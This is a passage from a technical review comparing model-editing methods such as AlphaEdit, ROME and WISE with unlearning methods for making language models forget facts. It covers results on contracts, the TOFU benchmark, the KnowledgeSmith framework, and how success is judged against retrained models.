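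A second experiment partly supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues used AlphaEdit to remove 40 contract answers from Llama-2-7B, the overlap on the retained contracts fell to 0.01, but on the real facts it was still 0.73. The protection seems to have covered general knowledge and missed the contracts. However, the preference-based method had the same two scores even though it trained on the retained contracts. Gradient difference, which also trained on them, kept an overlap of 0.80. Training on retained data therefore seems to help some methods but doesn't guarantee success. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit also reduced the overlap on the real facts, to 0.02.

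The similarity of the questions may also matter. All 400 come from two types of contract, so a question the model should refuse may look very much like one it should answer. Questions about authors and world facts are more varied, which makes it easier to keep a refusal from spreading to other questions.

The two tests differ in the source of the knowledge, the form of the questions and the number of items, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the reversal. A better test would fine-tune a model on both varied facts and contracts, then remove the same number of each. The reversal also isn't consistent across models, since gradient difference had the best combined score on both datasets with Mistral-7B.

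### Tailored refusals and merged questions

Li and colleagues made two changes to adapt editors to unlearning, the first of which concerns the new answer. An ordinary edit supplies an answer that fits the question, but they had assigned refusals at random from a list of stock phrases. Some edited models then produced misleading answers or stray words, which count as successful forgetting when measured by word overlap.

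They therefore had the model write a separate refusal for each question, such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." In a test with 20 facts, this cut AlphaEdit's overlap on reworded questions from 0.21 to 0.10. WISE also improved on reworded questions, from 0.56 to 0.48, but did worse on the original wording, where the overlap rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

Twenty people rated the answers that no longer revealed the fact. They found both editors' answers more relevant to the question when the refusals were tailored. They also found AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy, but WISE's slightly less trustworthy.

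The second change reduces the number of edits. ROME and MEMIT ruin a model if they make too many edits, and they normally need one edit per question because each question has its own answer. Many questions can share one refusal, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into one prompt and edited the model to answer it with a single refusal.

The table shows what happened to ROME with 80 facts to forget.

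| Questions per edit | Number of edits | Overlap on forgotten facts | Overlap on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Five questions per edit gave the best balance between removing the facts and limiting damage to the model. With fewer questions, the edits still damaged the model, and with ten, most of the facts remained. Results with MEMIT were similar.

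Merging makes forgetting easier because the same refusal can answer many different questions. It can't help with factual corrections, because five countries with new capitals need five different answers. Tailored refusals bring unlearning closer to ordinary editing, but someone, or the model itself, has to write an answer that wasn't in the original request.

### What unlearning benchmarks compare

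Li and colleagues did not compare their edited models with retrained ones. For the real facts, retraining would have meant repeating the main training of a large language model. For the contracts, it would have taken little compute, since they could have fine-tuned the original model on the 380 contract questions it was supposed to keep.

TOFU, a benchmark based on invented authors, was designed to allow this comparison. Because the authors do not exist, nothing about them appears in a model's earlier training. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of the model on all the authors and another on only those it should remember. The second copy serves as the retrained model.

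Yoon and colleagues explain that other benchmarks test different things. MUSE applies six criteria to copyrighted or private text. RWKU tests whether a model still reveals real-world knowledge under many kinds of questioning. WMDP measures how well a model answers questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security.

| Benchmark | Sign of success | Comparison with a retrained model |
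|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Similar probabilities for right and wrong answers to those of a retrained model | Yes |
| MUSE | Six criteria, including little verbatim repetition, little factual recall and no privacy leakage | For privacy leakage, but not for repetition or recall |
| RWKU | Failure to give the target knowledge, even under adversarial questioning | No |
| WMDP | Lower accuracy on hazardous topics | No |

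WMDP has no definite set of records to delete, so comparing a method with retraining would make little sense. Its scores measure how far a method suppresses an ability, which may be all a developer wants to know. Yoon and colleagues report that several later papers also use TOFU without the retrained model and measure only how rarely the right answer appears.

### Edited models beside a retrained one

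Hossain and Kagal (2025) made the comparison in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used ROME, WISE and IKE to try to make Llama-2-7B forget the answers to a tenth of TOFU's questions about invented authors. IKE puts examples of the desired answers in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

They tried three kinds of new answer: the word "dummy", a specific wrong answer, and an "avoidant" answer written by GPT-4. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's popular books, the avoidant answer was that the model had no information on them but could mention *Pride and Prejudice*.

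For each forgotten question, TOFU calculates a ratio comparing the probability the model assigns to a right answer with the probability it assigns to wrong ones. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the distribution of these ratios with the distribution for the retrained model. A very small value means that the models clearly differ, and Hossain and Kagal count anything above 0.05 as similar enough. Model utility combines nine measures of performance on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts.

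| Method | New answer | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | None | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME | "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE | Wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| IKE | Avoidant answer | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.452 |
| WISE | Avoidant answer | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.612 |
| Gradient difference | None | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.589 |
| Preference-based method | Refusal | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.538 |

Only ROME with "dummy" as the answer and IKE with wrong answers passed the test, and ROME badly damaged the model. With the other two kinds of answer, ROME left the model unable to produce any output for many questions. None of the four standard unlearning methods passed.

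No method that used a refusal or an avoidant answer came close to the retrained model, which is evidence against the idea that a model refuses when it has never seen the data. The retrained model's answers about the forgotten authors had an overlap of 0.41 with the right ones, even though it had never trained on those authors. It was evidently answering and getting some words right, perhaps by repeating parts of the question or guessing plausible details. Gradient difference reduced the overlap to 0.002, which is much further from the retrained model even though it looks like better forgetting.

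IKE's success with wrong answers calls for some caution. Hossain and Kagal took these answers from TOFU's list of altered answers, and the main score depends on the probability the model assigns to such answers, so the edit may have directly improved the score. IKE also passed without changing any weights, so the original model still contained everything it had learnt. A pass shows that two models behave alike on one measure, which is much weaker than the (ε, δ) condition for data deletion.

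The results provide little evidence about WISE, because the software did not apply its edits when the model generated text. The model therefore still gave nearly all the right answers, and its high utility was largely that of an unedited model.

### KnowledgeSmith's common framework

Luo and colleagues treat editing and unlearning as versions of one problem in KnowledgeSmith. The new parameters θ′ minimise three terms:

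L_task(θ′) + λ₁ L_pres(θ′) + λ₂ R(θ′, θ)

L_task measures how far the model is from the desired answers on questions whose answers should change. L_pres measures how much its other answers have changed when they should have stayed the same, and R limits the change to the parameters. The desired answer is a new fact in editing and a neutral response in unlearning, with no association between the question and the old answer.

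The formula helps compare methods because it separates each method's target from its side effects. It includes neither a forget set of training records nor a retrained model, so it covers removing an answer but not data deletion as Yoon and colleagues define it.

Luo and colleagues experimented on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They generated multiple-choice questions about biology, economics, history and physics, at three levels from broad concepts to specific details. They compared AlphaEdit with the unlearning method ReLearn, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. Language model judges then checked the models' answers to open-ended questions for failures.

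| Failure | Editing (%) | Unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old fact remains | 20 | 35 |
| Change spreads to related facts | 35 | 15 |
| Updated and related facts contradict each other | 30 | 12 |
| Performance on unrelated tasks falls | 18 | 10 |
| Complex instructions cause more errors | 22 | 18 |
| Hallucinations increase | 5 | 4 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that editing changes too much and unlearning too little. But they trained ReLearn to replace the old fact with a new one, because they consider this closer to real updates. Their experiment therefore mainly compares two ways to correct a fact and doesn't show how removing a fact compares with replacing it.

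This also matters for Luo and colleagues' test of five updates in a row. Accuracy on the first fact fell from 55.0 to 53.5 per cent with editing and from 54.2 to 27.2 per cent with unlearning. They treat a fall as damage, which makes sense if the model was supposed to keep the new answer, but a fall would have been welcome if the aim had been to remove the fact.

Many of the accuracy figures are also too low to show that a method worked. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scored 25 per cent after editing and 16.7 per cent after unlearning. Luo and colleagues count this as an advantage for editing. The scores in their detailed results are multiples of about 4.17 points, which suggests that the test had 24 questions. If so, the two methods differ by only two questions.

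The side effects on unrelated knowledge are clearer. When Luo and colleagues edited the smallest Llama model with 100 or more examples, its accuracy on a broad test often fell from 44 per cent to about the level of guessing. With edits at the middle level of detail, the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at about 81 per cent. Larger models may therefore lose less unrelated knowledge from this kind of editing, whether the new answer is a fact or a refusal.

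### What carries over

The idea of first locating the relevant weights carries over from editing to unlearning. AlphaEdit removed most of the 40 facts from Llama-2-7B by changing a small part of the network, and ROME could too when the questions were merged. But anyone required to delete particular records still has to find those records separately.

Locality tests are also useful in both areas. Without the retained questions, gradient ascent would have seemed a perfect way to forget 40 facts. Editing research also offers stricter tests, such as CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects, which could show whether a refusal has spread to a similar contract. For data deletion, though, some answers should change, so the tester should compare them with those of a model retrained without the deleted data.

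Editing and data deletion have different success criteria. An edit succeeds when the model gives the requested answer, and a refusal is as easy to check as a new fact. Data deletion is judged against a model retrained without the record, which may refuse, invent something or still give the old answer. A developer who only has to stop the model from revealing something can use an editor and test the refusals with many different questions. To claim that the record no longer has any influence, the developer needs a comparison with retraining or a proof.
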